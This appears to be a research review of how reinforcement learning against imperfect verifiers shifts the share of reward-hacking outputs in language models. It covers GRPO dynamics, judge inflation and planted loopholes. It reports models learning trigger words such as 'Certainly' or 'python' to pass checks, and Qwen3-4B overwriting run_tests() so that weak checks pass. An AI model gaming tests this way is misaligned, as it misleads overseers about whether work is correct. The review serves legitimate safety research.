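Gradient ascent on logits is also slow to reverse. In an example from *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019), a player tries to match an opponent's coin, which shows heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. Compared with the best fixed choice, a player using the multiplicative rule loses a nearly constant amount however long the game is, while the loss with the logit gradient grows with the game's length. A developer who fixes the verifier late in a run may have a similar problem, because each right solution in the last row of the table has a probability of about 0.01%, and its logit rises in proportion to that probability.

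### What counts as one output

The result depends on treating the 100 right solutions as separate competitors. If they share a single logit, rewarding one raises them all equally, so they compete with a combined probability of 0.1 against 0.02. The right solutions then win, and q is only about 0.25% when the pass rate reaches 92%. Conditioning gives 17% in both cases because the base model and the verifier are the same.

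Real outputs are somewhere in between. A long piece of reasoning almost never recurs word for word, so competition between exact strings would be negligible. Rad et al. and Lochab et al. both apply their equations to clusters of outputs that share a strategy, but the equations don't show how a real network clusters its outputs. If right solutions vary from problem to problem while "hard-code the expected answer" works on every problem, the exploit may have an advantage not reflected in its total probability.

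In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that training on a model's own samples keeps it as close as possible to where it started, even without a KL penalty. They prove that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training with a pass-or-fail reward converges to the always-passing distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the base model. This distribution is the conditioned optimum, so training reaches that optimum if the model can represent it.

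Their argument views training as an alternation between filtering the model's outputs down to those that pass and fitting the model to the result. If the fit is complete, the first round already reaches the conditioned optimum. With separate logits, one small step towards the filtered outputs changes θ(y) by an amount proportional to

π(y)/P − π(y) = π(y) · (1 − P) / P

which is the earlier slope divided by P. What matters is what the developer does next. Training to convergence on one fixed set of filtered base-model outputs recovers the base model's ratios. Taking a small step and then sampling again from the changed model, as GRPO does, produces the drift in the table.

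The experiments in *RL's Razor* don't settle which of these describes a large model. GRPO without a KL penalty moved models less than supervised training on outside answers that reached the same accuracy, but that comparison didn't include the conditioned optimum. A toy experiment did include it. A small network had to label images of digits as even or odd, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image. The network forgot less of an earlier task after supervised training on the closest fully correct distribution than after reinforcement learning. Forgetting tracked KL divergence closely in that experiment, so reinforcement learning probably didn't reach the closest solution.

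### When outputs share parameters

A network has no separate logit for each output, so an update that rewards one output also changes others, including outputs to different prompts. Barzdukas and colleagues showed this in Gemma 3 1B, a small open model. They first trained it to answer multiple-choice questions as either "Alice" or "Bob", with about equal probability. Alice answered correctly when the question had the label A and refused when it had the label B, and Bob did the reverse. The questions were otherwise the same. Reinforcement learning on A-labelled questions alone made the model answer as Alice almost every time. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A and fell from 40% to zero on B.

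Conditioning each prompt separately would have left the B questions unchanged. An exploit that often passes the verifier on some training prompts could spread in the same way to prompts where the base model rarely used it.

Moya and colleagues give an equation for the general case. They divide outputs into right ones (G), accepted errors (H) and rejected ones (N), and they assume exact gradient ascent with a verifier that passes every right output. For each group, let s be the gradient of the logarithm of its total probability, the direction in parameter space that raises it fastest. Then

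d/dt log [ q / (1 − q) ] = P(1 − P) · [ (s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q · ‖s_H − s_G‖² ]

The error share grows exactly when the sum in the brackets is positive.

The first term is "correctness-to-hack leakage". Training moves the model towards whatever distinguishes right outputs from rejected ones, and leakage is positive if this change helps accepted errors more than it helps right outputs. For example, if rejected programs are mostly long and tangled, training favors short programs, which may benefit hard-coded answers more than general solutions. Leakage is negative if training mainly teaches a skill that only right solutions need, such as a correct algorithm.

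The second term, "hack bias", comes from accepted errors that training already rewards. They make up a fraction q of the passing outputs, so they contribute that fraction of the update, in their own direction. This term is never negative. If s_H and s_G are equal, both this term and the leakage are zero, and q does not change.

With negative leakage there is a threshold. The error share grows only if

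q > −leakage / ‖s_H − s_G‖²

In the example with a single logit for all the right solutions, leakage is −1 and hack bias is 2q, so the threshold is 50%. With 100 separate right solutions, leakage is −0.01 and hack bias is 1.01q, so the threshold is about 1%. A starting share of 17% is below the first threshold and above the second, so q falls in the first case and rises in the second.

True success is P(1 − q), so it can rise even while the error share grows. Moya and colleagues show that reward rises while true success falls somewhere along the run if and only if, at some moment,

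P · dq/dt > (1 − q) · dP/dt

The left side is the rate at which true success falls as passing outputs shift towards errors, and the right side is the rate at which it rises because more outputs pass. With the hundred separate solutions, the gain is slightly larger at first. True success rises from 10% to about 10.05% by the time the pass rate reaches 13%, then declines.

Moya and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations of a one-step decision problem. With an initial error share of 10%, reward and true success both rose. At 30%, true success rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout the recorded period. Conditioning on acceptance would have kept each error share at its initial value and raised true success in all three cases.

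The growth condition applies only to the current moment. The three directions change as the model learns, so an error share that is growing now may later shrink. The probabilities are also averages over all prompts, so a growing q may partly reflect the model passing more hard prompts.

A KL penalty limits how far this can go, but at common penalty strengths the bound is too loose to be useful. Along the exact gradient path, the divergence from the base model is at most (1 − P₀)/β, where P₀ is the initial pass rate and β is the penalty strength. The probability of accepted errors can change by at most the square root of half that divergence. With P₀ = 0.12 and β = 0.01, this limit is 6.6, but a probability can't change by more than 1. At this pass rate, the bound is informative only when β is above 0.44. It applies equally to increases and decreases.

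### Exploits that training never samples

Training cannot directly reward an exploit that the model never tries. If the exploit has probability h on each sample, the chance that it appears at least once in N samples is

1 − (1 − h)^N

A run of 200 updates, each with 64 prompts and eight outputs per prompt, produces 102,400 samples. If h = 0.00001, the chance that at least one of them is an exploit is about 64%. In the other 36% of such runs, the exploit never appears, so it never earns any reward.

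The calculation applies to an exploit that works on every prompt. If the exploit works on only one prompt, and the run visits that prompt ten times, there are 80 chances to find it and the probability of finding it is about 0.08%. Training is therefore much more likely to discover an exploit that works everywhere, such as making the test program exit early, than a trick that works on a single problem, even if the two are equally improbable in any one attempt.

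Limited sampling can keep q below its conditioned value on the hardest prompts. Suppose the base model passes a prompt once in 100,000 attempts, and only by cheating. At the conditioned optimum, every output on that prompt is a hack. In a real run, the model will most likely never pass the prompt, so GRPO has nothing to reinforce. Training can miss rare correct solutions for the same reason.

A single appearance may not be enough for the model to learn an exploit, either, because how much the exploit is reinforced depends on the rest of its group. Its advantage is about +2.6 if it is the only pass among eight outputs, but only +1 if four of the eight pass. A newly found exploit is therefore reinforced most where the model has no other way to pass. Lochab and colleagues add that an output with a probability far below one over the group size rarely appears in a group, and tends to lose probability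 to the passing outputs that do appear. They conclude that such outputs cannot recover, but this is too strong for a long training run, because the small chances of appearing add up over many groups.

The value of h can also change during training. Rad and colleagues show that a strategy with zero probability stays at zero in their model, but a language model gives almost every string some probability, and training on other strings can raise that probability through shared parameters before the string first appears. If learning a milder trick halfway through the run made the exploit ten times as likely, the chance of discovering it would rise from 64% to over 99%. A low initial frequency is therefore weaker protection when related behavior is earning reward.

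### When the model cannot represent the optimum

The derivation of the penalized optimum allowed the model to be any distribution at all. A real model can represent only some distributions, and Dymetman argues that a weak KL penalty may then favor those that concentrate on a few passing outputs. For any two distributions that the model can reach, the difference in the objective is

(difference in pass rate) − β · (difference in KL divergence from the base model)

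As β shrinks, even a tiny advantage in pass rate outweighs a large difference in closeness to the base model. A model can reach a very high pass rate by memorizing one passing output, which requires only the right next token at each step. Reproducing the base model's proportions over all passing outputs is harder, because the probabilities of early tokens have to reflect which continuations will pass.

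The prompt with the 2% exploit shows how this could affect q. Suppose the model can either keep the base model's proportions and pass 95% of the time, or write the exploit and pass 99% of the time. The KL divergences are about 1.8 and 3.8, respectively. The first option is better if β is above roughly 0.02, which makes q 17%, while a lower β favors the second and makes q 100%. β therefore affects the error share here, although it has no effect when the distributions are unrestricted.

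Dymetman's demonstration uses sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three. A sequence passes if its first and last tokens match, which nine of the 27 do, and the base model passes about 35% of the time. The trained model chooses its third token based only on the second, so it cannot check for a match directly. At β = 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on just one of them. The six passing sequences that use two different tokens had almost no probability left, though they would have about 49% at the conditioned optimum. The restriction explains only part of this gap. The best restricted model that Dymetman found was about 0.37 from the conditioned optimum in total variation (the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any set of outputs), while the weakly penalized model ended about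 0.67 away.

Even without the restriction, a model that could represent the optimum collapsed onto very few outputs when Dymetman trained it from the base model with a weak penalty. This happened because early training raised the pass rate quickly but led the model away from the optimum. Starting from a solution found with a moderate penalty greatly reduced the collapse.

Every passing sequence in this example is equally valid, so the experiment shows a loss of variety and not a rise in errors. Dymetman presents the argument as a qualitative prediction without a formal guarantee. If a model collapses onto one passing output, q becomes zero if that output is right and one if it is wrong. An exploit that is short and the same for every prompt is probably easier to produce reliably than a full solution, which would make a q of one more likely.

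### Effects on the error share

The table shows how each mechanism affects q for a single prompt, where g and h are the total probabilities the base model assigns to correct and incorrect outputs that pass the verifier.

| Mechanism | Error share q | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio-preserving updates, or full training on a fixed set of filtered base-model outputs | Stays at h / (g + h) | Trained model matches filtered base-model samples, prompt by prompt |
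| Gradient ascent on separate logits | Goes to 0 or 1, depending on whether the likeliest passing strategy is right | Small initial leads grow and passing outputs lose variety |
| Shared parameters | Rises or falls with leakage and hack bias | Exploits spread to prompts where they were rare |
| Limited sampling | Stays near 0 if right solutions pass but the exploit never appears; undefined if nothing passes | Repeated runs differ sharply |
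| Restricted model with a weak KL penalty | May go towards 0 or 1 as β shrinks | Changing β changes q |

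## Ordinary weak tests, studied by resampling and by training

The simplest way to condition a model on passing is to leave its weights alone and draw samples until one passes. If the base model passes a prompt with probability P, the chance that this procedure returns a particular passing output y is

base(y) · [ 1 + (1 − P) + (1 − P)² + … ] = base(y) / P

where each further term allows for one more failed attempt before y appears. This is the conditioned optimum, so resampling cannot depart from the prediction. It is still informative, because it shows how large the error share q is for real models and ordinary tests, and it gives a baseline for training.

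### Resampling until the tests pass

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how often programs that pass weak tests are correct. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python problems whose unit tests cover few inputs, and judged correctness with HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests to the same problems. They collected at least 200 programs per HumanEval problem and 50 per MBPP problem from each model, kept those that passed the original tests, and calculated the share that also passed the extended tests. This share is the accuracy a model would reach with unlimited attempts.

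The models ranged from CodeGen and Vicuna 7B up to GPT-4o, so the scores themselves are now history. The pattern is more durable. The less often a model solved a problem on one attempt, the more of its passing programs were wrong, and the relationship was close to linear across model families. Several of the weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o however many times they tried. In general, resampling cannot help a weak model catch up with a strong one if

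P(strong model is right) > P(weak model is right | it passes)

because more attempts do not change the right-hand side.

Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models have less true understanding of the problems, and they may be right, but the correlation could arise without that difference. If two models' wrong programs pass equally often, the model that is wrong more often will still have a larger share of wrong programs among those that pass, for the same reason that q is high on hard prompts. Much of the effect came from problems with poor tests. The relationship was steeper on the 70 of 150 HumanEval problems and 128 of 321 MBPP problems where fewer than 90% of the passing programs were right.

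The error share also rises with the number of attempts, even though each attempt is independent of the last, because easy problems pass early and drop out. Stroebl and colleagues give a simple model with two kinds of problem, fitted to Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. In the model, every correct program passes, and so does a quarter of the wrong ones. The last two rows below follow from their figures.

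| | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all problems | 58% | 42% |
| Right on one attempt | 87% | 13% |
| Passes on one attempt | 90% | 35% |
| Error share q | 4% | 63% |

With one attempt per problem, 16% of the passing programs are wrong. With unlimited attempts, every problem eventually gets a passing program, and 28% of those programs are wrong. Accuracy also rises, from 56% to 72%. The model and its q on each kind of problem are the same in both cases, as in the earlier example of a training set with easy and hard prompts.

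Whether the extra attempts are worth making depends on how much harm a wrong program does. On the hard problems in this model, trying again is worthwhile only if a wrong program does less than about 0.6 times as much harm as a right one does good. In the actual samples, when that ratio was set to four, the best policy for all four Llama and Code Llama models was to stop after at most five attempts.

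The wrong programs that Stroebl and colleagues print contain ordinary bugs. One was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also converted them to integers, which the original tests missed because they contained only integers. Another sorted number words but dropped duplicates. A third used a loop that produced the correct output but ran too slowly on the large inputs in the extended tests, which is an error only if the task implied a time limit.

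The extended tests can also be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues dropped 28 MBPP problems on which every program that passed the original tests, whichever model wrote it, failed the extended ones. They did so because the extended tests were probably at fault. This filter would miss problems on which the extended tests reject only some of the correct programs.

### Selecting for a model judge

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, compared selection with training when the verifier is a language model judge that is given an answer but no reference to check it against. The selection method was best-of-N, which draws N outputs and returns one that the judge accepts. With a pass-or-fail judge, this approaches exact conditioning on acceptance as N grows.

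Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent programming problems and then judged them itself. Unit tests that the judge never saw determined which programs were correct. The judge accepted about 47% of single programs and 88% of selected ones, but the fraction that were correct rose only from 27% to 29%. So at least 43% of the accepted programs were wrong before selection, and at least 67% were wrong after it. A similar gap appeared on competition mathematics with another model.

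The training experiment produced the same kind of inflation. Qwen3-4B answered school mathematics questions in a format that suppressed its reasoning and kept its accuracy low, then judged its own answers. Zhou used direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of one answer relative to another, to train the model to prefer the answers it had accepted. The judge's pass rate on new questions rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou instead rewarded exact matches with the reference answer, accuracy rose by 3 points and the judge's pass rate did not inflate, so the judge caused the inflation.

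These results show that inflation of this size can occur without any change to the weights. They don't show that training produced the same mix of answers as selection would have, because the two experiments used different models and different tasks. Before training, the judge passed about 96% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones. If those rates held on every question, filtering the base model's answers would have raised accuracy from 21% to 28%, whereas training left it at 20%. This comparison is rough because the rates are averages and may differ between questions, and because the trained model was answering questions it had not trained on.

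The judge's false-positive rate on the model's own wrong answers rose from 65% to 91%, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the model learned to deceive, because conditioning would also raise the rate. At the conditioned optimum every output passes, so the false-positive rate on the remaining wrong outputs is 100%, even if the base model could already write every one of them.

The variation between runs is harder to reconcile with conditioning. Zhou repeated the training with Gemma-3-12B as both model and judge, using five random seeds. In three runs the judge's pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points with no significant change in accuracy, and in the other two it did not rise. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar split in another study, where 5 of 10 runs against a pass-or-fail judge collapsed, mostly onto empty outputs. Conditioning gives only one result for a given base model and judge, so this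 split looks more like small early leads growing during training.

Most of the judge's weakness came from seeing the trained model's answer before forming its own. Even when told to recompute the answer and reject if uncertain, the judge passed 72% of the model's wrong answers. When Zhou made it write down its own answer first, it passed 1.2%. This method requires a judge that can do the task. On the programming problems, committing to a solution first helped every judge except the smallest, whose solutions were usually wrong.

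### One model, two test suites

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reports the most direct comparison so far between training with ordinary weak tests and training with better ones. Zhang preregistered the main analyses, fixing them in writing before the data existed.

Zhang compared two sets of GRPO runs that used the same 250 MBPP tasks, seeds and settings and differed only in the tests used to compute the reward. One set used MBPP's original tests, about three per task, which Zhang calls leaky. The other used only the extra tests from MBPP+, about 105 per task. Each set had five runs of 400 steps with no KL penalty, and Zhang repeated the whole design with three small models.

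Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per task from each base model and recorded what fraction of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. This fraction estimates q for each task. If training keeps the base model's proportions, the fraction of rewarded programs that fail the extra tests should stay about the same for each task during training.

| | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | deepseek-coder-1.3b | Llama-3.2-1B |
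|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between the audit and training | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| The same, leaving out tasks with no errors in the audit | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Error share on leaky tasks minus that on the rest | 43.8 points | 45.6 points | 34.4 points |
| Trend in the error share during training | Flat | Slight fall | Flat |

For the Qwen model, 45.9% of rewarded programs on the 77 leaky tasks failed the extra tests, against 2.1% on the other 173. The correlation was still 0.79 after Zhang controlled for difficulty, so difficulty does not explain it. A rank correlation shows only that the order of the tasks was preserved, but the overall error share was also similar, at 15.3% in the base model's samples, 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. These pooled figures may weight the tasks differently, so the match could be partly luck.

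The audit can miss errors because it draws only sixteen samples per task. If 14 of them pass and 5% of a task's passing programs are wrong, the audit will find no error about half the time. During training, accepted errors turned up on 74 tasks that the audit had marked as clean. The worst misses were on tasks that the base model hardly ever passed. On one such task in each model family, only one to four samples passed and the audit found no errors in them, but more than half of the programs rewarded in training were wrong.

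Zhang also checked whether the untrained models already made the same mistakes. Eleven recurring errors, each with a characteristic wrong output, accounted for much of the misdirected reward. Zhang sampled again from the untrained models and kept only the programs that passed the original tests and failed the extra ones. For 9 of the 11 errors, the characteristic output was at least as common in these filtered samples as in training. Other ways of pooling the data gave 7 and 10. Without the filter, the output was less common than in training every time. Conditioning predicts both results, because training makes an error more frequent among all outputs, and so does filtering the untrained models' samples.

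The models also did not settle on particular wrong programs. For the largest recurring error, the 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were all different. This rules out memorizing one string, but a model could still come to favor one mistaken idea and write it in many ways.

### A right pass and a wrong pass in the same group

GRPO gives every passing program in a group the same advantage, so the reward doesn't favor correct passing programs over incorrect ones. The ratio of correct to incorrect passes can still change, because the programs start with different probabilities and the same model parameters also produce other outputs.

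In 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program failed the extra tests, so all the positive advantage went to incorrect programs. The problem was concentrated on tasks where every passing sample in the audit was an error. On those tasks, only 15% of the groups with mixed rewards contained a correct program, compared with 99% on clean tasks.

Zhang checked two of the models for shifts too small to appear in the samples, by comparing how much training had raised the log-probability of correct and incorrect programs of similar length that passed the tests. Zhang found no reliable difference down to the measurement's limit, which was between 0.001 and 0.0024 nats per token. That limit is fairly tight, but small differences add up over a program. A difference of 0.0024 nats per token would shift the odds between two 100-token programs by about 27%.

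### How much the MBPP runs can show

The runs were short for detecting drift, more so than the step count suggests. In the Qwen runs, Zhang found 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests, or 8.82% of all outputs. That implies about 32,000 outputs over five runs, or 16 per step, which is two groups of eight. With 250 tasks, each task came up about three times per run. Three updates on a task leave little time for one passing strategy to overtake another, unless training on the other tasks drives the change. Conditioning predicts the flat error share seen in these runs, but a slow drift would look much the same over so few updates.

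Zhang preregistered a longer test, with three new 800-step runs on each of the deepseek and Llama models, each run using a different seed. The share of groups whose only passes were errors did not grow in either model. For the deepseek model, the test could have detected growth of about 0.4 points per 100 steps. The Llama test was much weaker and would have missed a four-point rise over the whole run about 63% of the time. These runs used the same 250 tasks, so each task still came up only about six times.

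The labels are also open to dispute. Zhang classified all 2,821 programs under written rules and confirmed 48% as wrong, with an interval from 36% to 61%. In the other cases, the extra tests rejected correct code, used inputs the task did not allow, assumed a different convention or hit a resource limit. The confirmed share was 69% under the first version of the rules and fell as Zhang revised them. It was 45% for the deepseek model and 63% for Llama, whose programs received the least scrutiny. If the 48% figure is accurate, about 7% of the rewarded Qwen programs were wrong, not 15%.

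Faulty extra tests could also inflate the correlation between the audit and training. If the extra tests for a task reject nearly every correct program, that task will look leaky both before and during training, whatever the model learns. This objection applies less to the flat trend, because Zhang found no growth among the confirmed errors either.

The weak tests did little damage. The Qwen runs with the original tests had a pass rate 8.4 points higher than the runs with the extra tests, and nearly all of the difference came from incorrect programs that the original tests accepted. But on held-out tasks scored by the extra tests, the models trained with the extra tests scored only 0.20 points higher, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74. Zhang had decided in advance to count a gap of up to 1.5 points as harmless. However, training itself raised scores on held-out MBPP tasks by only 2 to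 3 points, so there was little improvement for even a badly corrupted reward to undo.

The only hint of harm was on held-out tasks that the audit had flagged as leaky, where the Qwen models trained on the original tests did 1.6 points worse. Zhang found this in a post hoc analysis. Five tasks accounted for 60% of the gap, and without them the interval included zero. The deepseek models showed the reverse.

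These results provide little evidence about deliberate exploits. A scan of the rewarded errors found no sign of exploits, and small models writing a single short function have few ways to attack the checker. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary bugs survive training roughly in proportion to how often the base model makes them, at least at the start of a run.

### Errors that researchers inject

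Researchers can control what kind of mistake a verifier makes by adding errors to a reliable one. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) added random errors in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP without a KL penalty, using the fraction of tests passed as the reward. With some probability, they inverted every test result for a group of outputs, redrawing the errors each time the task came up.

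The model scored 0.49 before training and 0.89 after it with reliable tests. Inverting up to 20% of the groups lowered the score by less than a point on average, and inverting 30% lowered it by about two. The intervals are wider than these differences (at 20%, from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8). The best scores fell by about 8 points when 40% were inverted.

Inverting a whole group reverses the sign of every advantage in it. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is

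(1 − p) · A + p · (−A) = (1 − 2p) · A

so at 20% the average update points the right way with 60% of its strength. Errors that hit outputs separately did more harm, since they change the ranking inside a group. At a rate of 10%, inverting whole groups lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.891, inverting individual programs lowered it to 0.864, and inverting individual test results to 0.854. Most of these comparisons rest on few runs. Other models may also be less tolerant: Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards for 30% of the questions were flipped.

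Real verifier errors also cluster within groups. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026), a study of outputs from Qwen2.5 models, reports a correlation of 0.53 between errors on outputs to the same prompt, although differences in difficulty between prompts may explain part of the clustering. Errors that cluster within a group do not necessarily persist across visits to a task. In the MBPP runs, the errors in inverted groups were perfectly correlated within each group but still averaged out, because the error was redrawn the next time training returned to the task.

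Plesner and colleagues also trained against two language-model judges that predicted whether each test would pass, though they did not inject persistent errors. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. With the smaller judge, the score then fell to 0.652 while the judge's reward kept rising. Each judge was used in only one run, so the comparison doesn't establish what the smaller one got wrong.

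In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira and colleagues directly compared random and persistent errors. They trained two models on sums of decimal numbers for 500 steps, with new problems at every step. The table gives the percentage of new problems solved in one attempt.

| Verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| No errors | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Passes half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
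| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Passes answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Passes anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Passes anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

With "Certainly", the models put the word at the start and then mostly reasoned correctly. Once every output passed, all the advantages were zero and learning stopped. With "python", the models wrote code they could not run and then made up its output.

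The conditioning prediction clearly fails in the last row. That verifier never rejects a right answer, so the Qwen model should have ended at 20.6% or above, but it ended at 0.6%. The training dynamics must have caused the fall.

Another experiment by Egashira and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They halved the range of wrong answers that the verifier passed, so that it accepted near misses only above the right answer or only below it. Fewer of the base model's errors now passed, so conditioning would give a lower error share. But the trained models did worse, especially OLMo3-7B, probably because they learned from the one-sided range to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

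To find out which triggers cause a collapse, Egashira and colleagues trained OLMo3-7B with about 60 different three-token phrases, each of which made any output containing it pass. They measured how often the base model used each phrase and the phrase's conditional advantage, the average advantage that outputs containing it would receive from an error-free verifier. A negative value means these outputs are worse than average. Common phrases with negative values tended to cause a collapse, while rare ones died out. Phrases with positive values usually led to a plateau.

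Two of the phrases had almost the same conditional advantage. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of the base model's outputs, and training on it reduced accuracy to 2%, with the model repeating its prompt. "Let me verify" appeared in 5.9% of outputs, and accuracy reached 89% as the phrase disappeared. If the passing outputs had kept their original proportions, errors would have made up at most about 44% of passes for "Reason step by" and 27% for "Let me verify", pooling all the problems. After training, the error share was nearly 100% for the first phrase and nearly zero for the second. This fits the threshold that Moya and colleagues derived, above which the share grows and below which it shrinks, though a single pair of phrases is not enough to confirm it.

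The MBPP errors may have stayed in proportion because each was specific to one task. A bug in one function gets no reward on the next task, whereas a keyword passes on every problem, so every update in the run can reinforce the same habit. Run length may also explain the difference, since the arithmetic runs had 128,000 outputs each and a 400-step MBPP run had about 6,400. No experiment has yet separated these two explanations.

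The collapse required a persistent verifier error. When the verifier passed outputs containing "python" only 80% of the time, the models learned slowly but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, they stopped exploiting the keyword, because a right answer received twice the average reward of a wrong one with the keyword, which was enough for training to separate the two. Occasionally using an error-free verifier helped less. Using it on one step in ten repaired most of the damage from "Certainly", but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step.

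The same keyword had no effect on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned. The model never wrote "python" during training, so the verifier never rewarded the keyword.

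## Planted loopholes and the starting frequency of exploits

To study how an exploit's starting frequency affects training, researchers plant a loophole, measure how often the model uses it before training, and track that rate during training. When Egashira and colleagues rewarded any output containing "python", two models collapsed, while a third, which never wrote the word, did not change.

What such an experiment can show depends on what the loophole pays. If an exploit earns the same reward as a right answer, the conditioned optimum keeps the ratio between them at the base model's h/g, so the starting frequency should predict the final share. If the exploit earns a bonus b on top, the ratio at the penalized optimum is

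(h / g) · e^(b/β)

With a bonus of 0.1 and β = 0.01, the second factor is about 22,000, so an exploit that starts out a thousand times rarer than right answers ends up about 22 times as common. As β goes to zero, the exploit takes over from any starting frequency above zero, and that frequency can affect only how long this takes.

### A secret word that earns a bonus

The exploit pays more than honest work in Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), from a company that offers hosted training. Its researchers gave writing tasks to Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, and combined two scores:

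reward = (1 − w) · visible + w · hidden

The visible score measures how well the text follows the written instructions. The hidden score is 1 if the text contains a secret word and 0 otherwise. The prompt never mentions that such a word exists. If two texts follow the instructions equally well, the one with the word always scores higher overall.

To test the effect of starting frequency, the researchers asked for a story about an ancient forest and rewarded a different word in each run. Each run lasted 100 steps, with 128 outputs per step. The third and fifth columns below are derived from the reported figures.

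| Word | Stories with the word before training | Expected number per batch | Steps until half the stories have it | Average rise in log-odds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| forgotten | 7.81% | 10 | 11 | 0.22 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 2 | 18 | 0.23 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 0.6 | 44 | 0.12 |
| copper | 0.31% | 0.4 | 45 | 0.13 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | 0.2 | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) | 0.06 |

If every step multiplied the odds of the word by the same factor, its frequency would follow a logistic curve and the last column would be constant. The column is nearly constant for "forgotten" and "midnight". At 0.23 per step, doubling the starting frequency saves three steps, in line with the three to five that Prime Intellect reports for words above 1%. But the three rarer words took far longer to reach half of all stories than the 23 to 28 steps that rate predicts.

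The wait for a word's first appearance explains little of the difference, since even "Tuesday" should turn up within five or six batches on average. The larger problem is that most later batches don't contain it either, so they give it no reward. Gradient ascent should produce this slowdown because it reinforces an output in proportion to how often the model samples it. With GRPO's normalization and large groups, the log-odds of a word with frequency p should rise in proportion to √(p(1 − p)). A single constant then gives about 9, 23, 44, 53 and 76 steps for the five words, each within about 30% of the actual result. Five runs cannot establish the formula, but it fits them much better than a constant rate does.

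The starting frequencies are uncertain. All of them are multiples of 1/640, which suggests that they come from a sample of 640 stories. If so, "Tuesday" appeared in only one story, and the 95% interval for its true frequency runs from 0.004% to 0.9%. This uncertainty does not explain the slowdown, because even if each of the three rarer words started at the bottom of its 95% interval, its log-odds rose by only 0.10 to 0.18 per step.

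Prime Intellect concludes that rare hacks emerge slowly but that no level of rarity rules them out. The runs support this down to a frequency of about one in a thousand. A 100-step run has 12,800 outputs, so a word the model writes once in a million stories would have about a 1.3% chance of appearing at all. A much longer run might produce the word, but these runs don't show how long that would take.

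Rewarding the word "Tuesday" also changed how often other words appeared. Nine other tracked words changed in frequency by over five percentage points, and "iron" rose by 20 points. The researchers attribute this to a shift from atmospheric fairy tales to adventure stories, where a day of the week fits better. Conditioning would also produce such shifts, since the base model's few stories containing "Tuesday" are probably unlike the rest. Comparing the trained model's stories with those few would show whether training had any effect beyond conditioning, but collecting even a hundred "Tuesday" stories from the base model would take about 64,000 samples.

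### Easy and hard tasks

The delay also depends on what other rewards are available to the model. With "silver" as the secret word, Prime Intellect kept the prompt the same and changed how the visible score counted its instructions.

| What the visible score required | Visible score during training | Steps until half the texts contain "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| All instructions at once | Stayed near 0 | 38 |
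| Only the easiest instruction | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Any one instruction | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| The average over all instructions | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| The average over seven instructions | Rose from 0.72 to 0.9 | 77 |

When every text in a group has the same visible score, whether because all succeed or all fail, the secret word alone determines the advantage. When visible scores vary, everything else that raises the reward also affects the advantage. The researchers conclude that tasks of moderate difficulty resist hacking best. The table supports this loosely, since the two settings with improvable scores are 19 steps apart, while one of them is only 7 steps slower than a trivially easy setting.

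Attempts to discourage the word "silver" backfired. An instruction to avoid the letter v, which rules out the word, led to more hacking, apparently because it made a high visible score harder to reach. A system prompt that told the model not to write about metals moved the takeover from step 64 to step 41, and from step 66 to step 53 with a 3B model. The researchers suggest that mentioning metals makes "silver" more likely, even in an instruction not to write about them. If they are right, the prompt caused an earlier takeover by raising the word's starting frequency. Sampling from the untrained model with and without the prompt would test this.

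### Overwriting the tests for equal pay

To test conditioning, an exploit must earn exactly the same reward as a correct answer. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) meets this requirement and reports 325 GRPO runs on LeetCode programming problems. A program earned 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing either the true tests or a weaker check that the loophole exposed.

In most runs, the prompt described run_tests() as the function that would evaluate the solution, but did not show it. A model could therefore write its own run_tests(), which the weaker check would run. A version that printed a few values and raised no errors would pass.

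Before training, Qwen3-4B, the larger of the two models, overwrote the tests to pass, or tried to, in 0.09% of its outputs. In every 200-step run with the same loophole and the same 992 training problems, hacks became more common than correct answers after about 80 to 100 steps. The trained models hacked in about 79% of their outputs on test problems, even though those prompts gave the evaluation function a different name. In another 14%, they solved the problem but also overwrote the tests. Models trained without the loophole almost never hacked.

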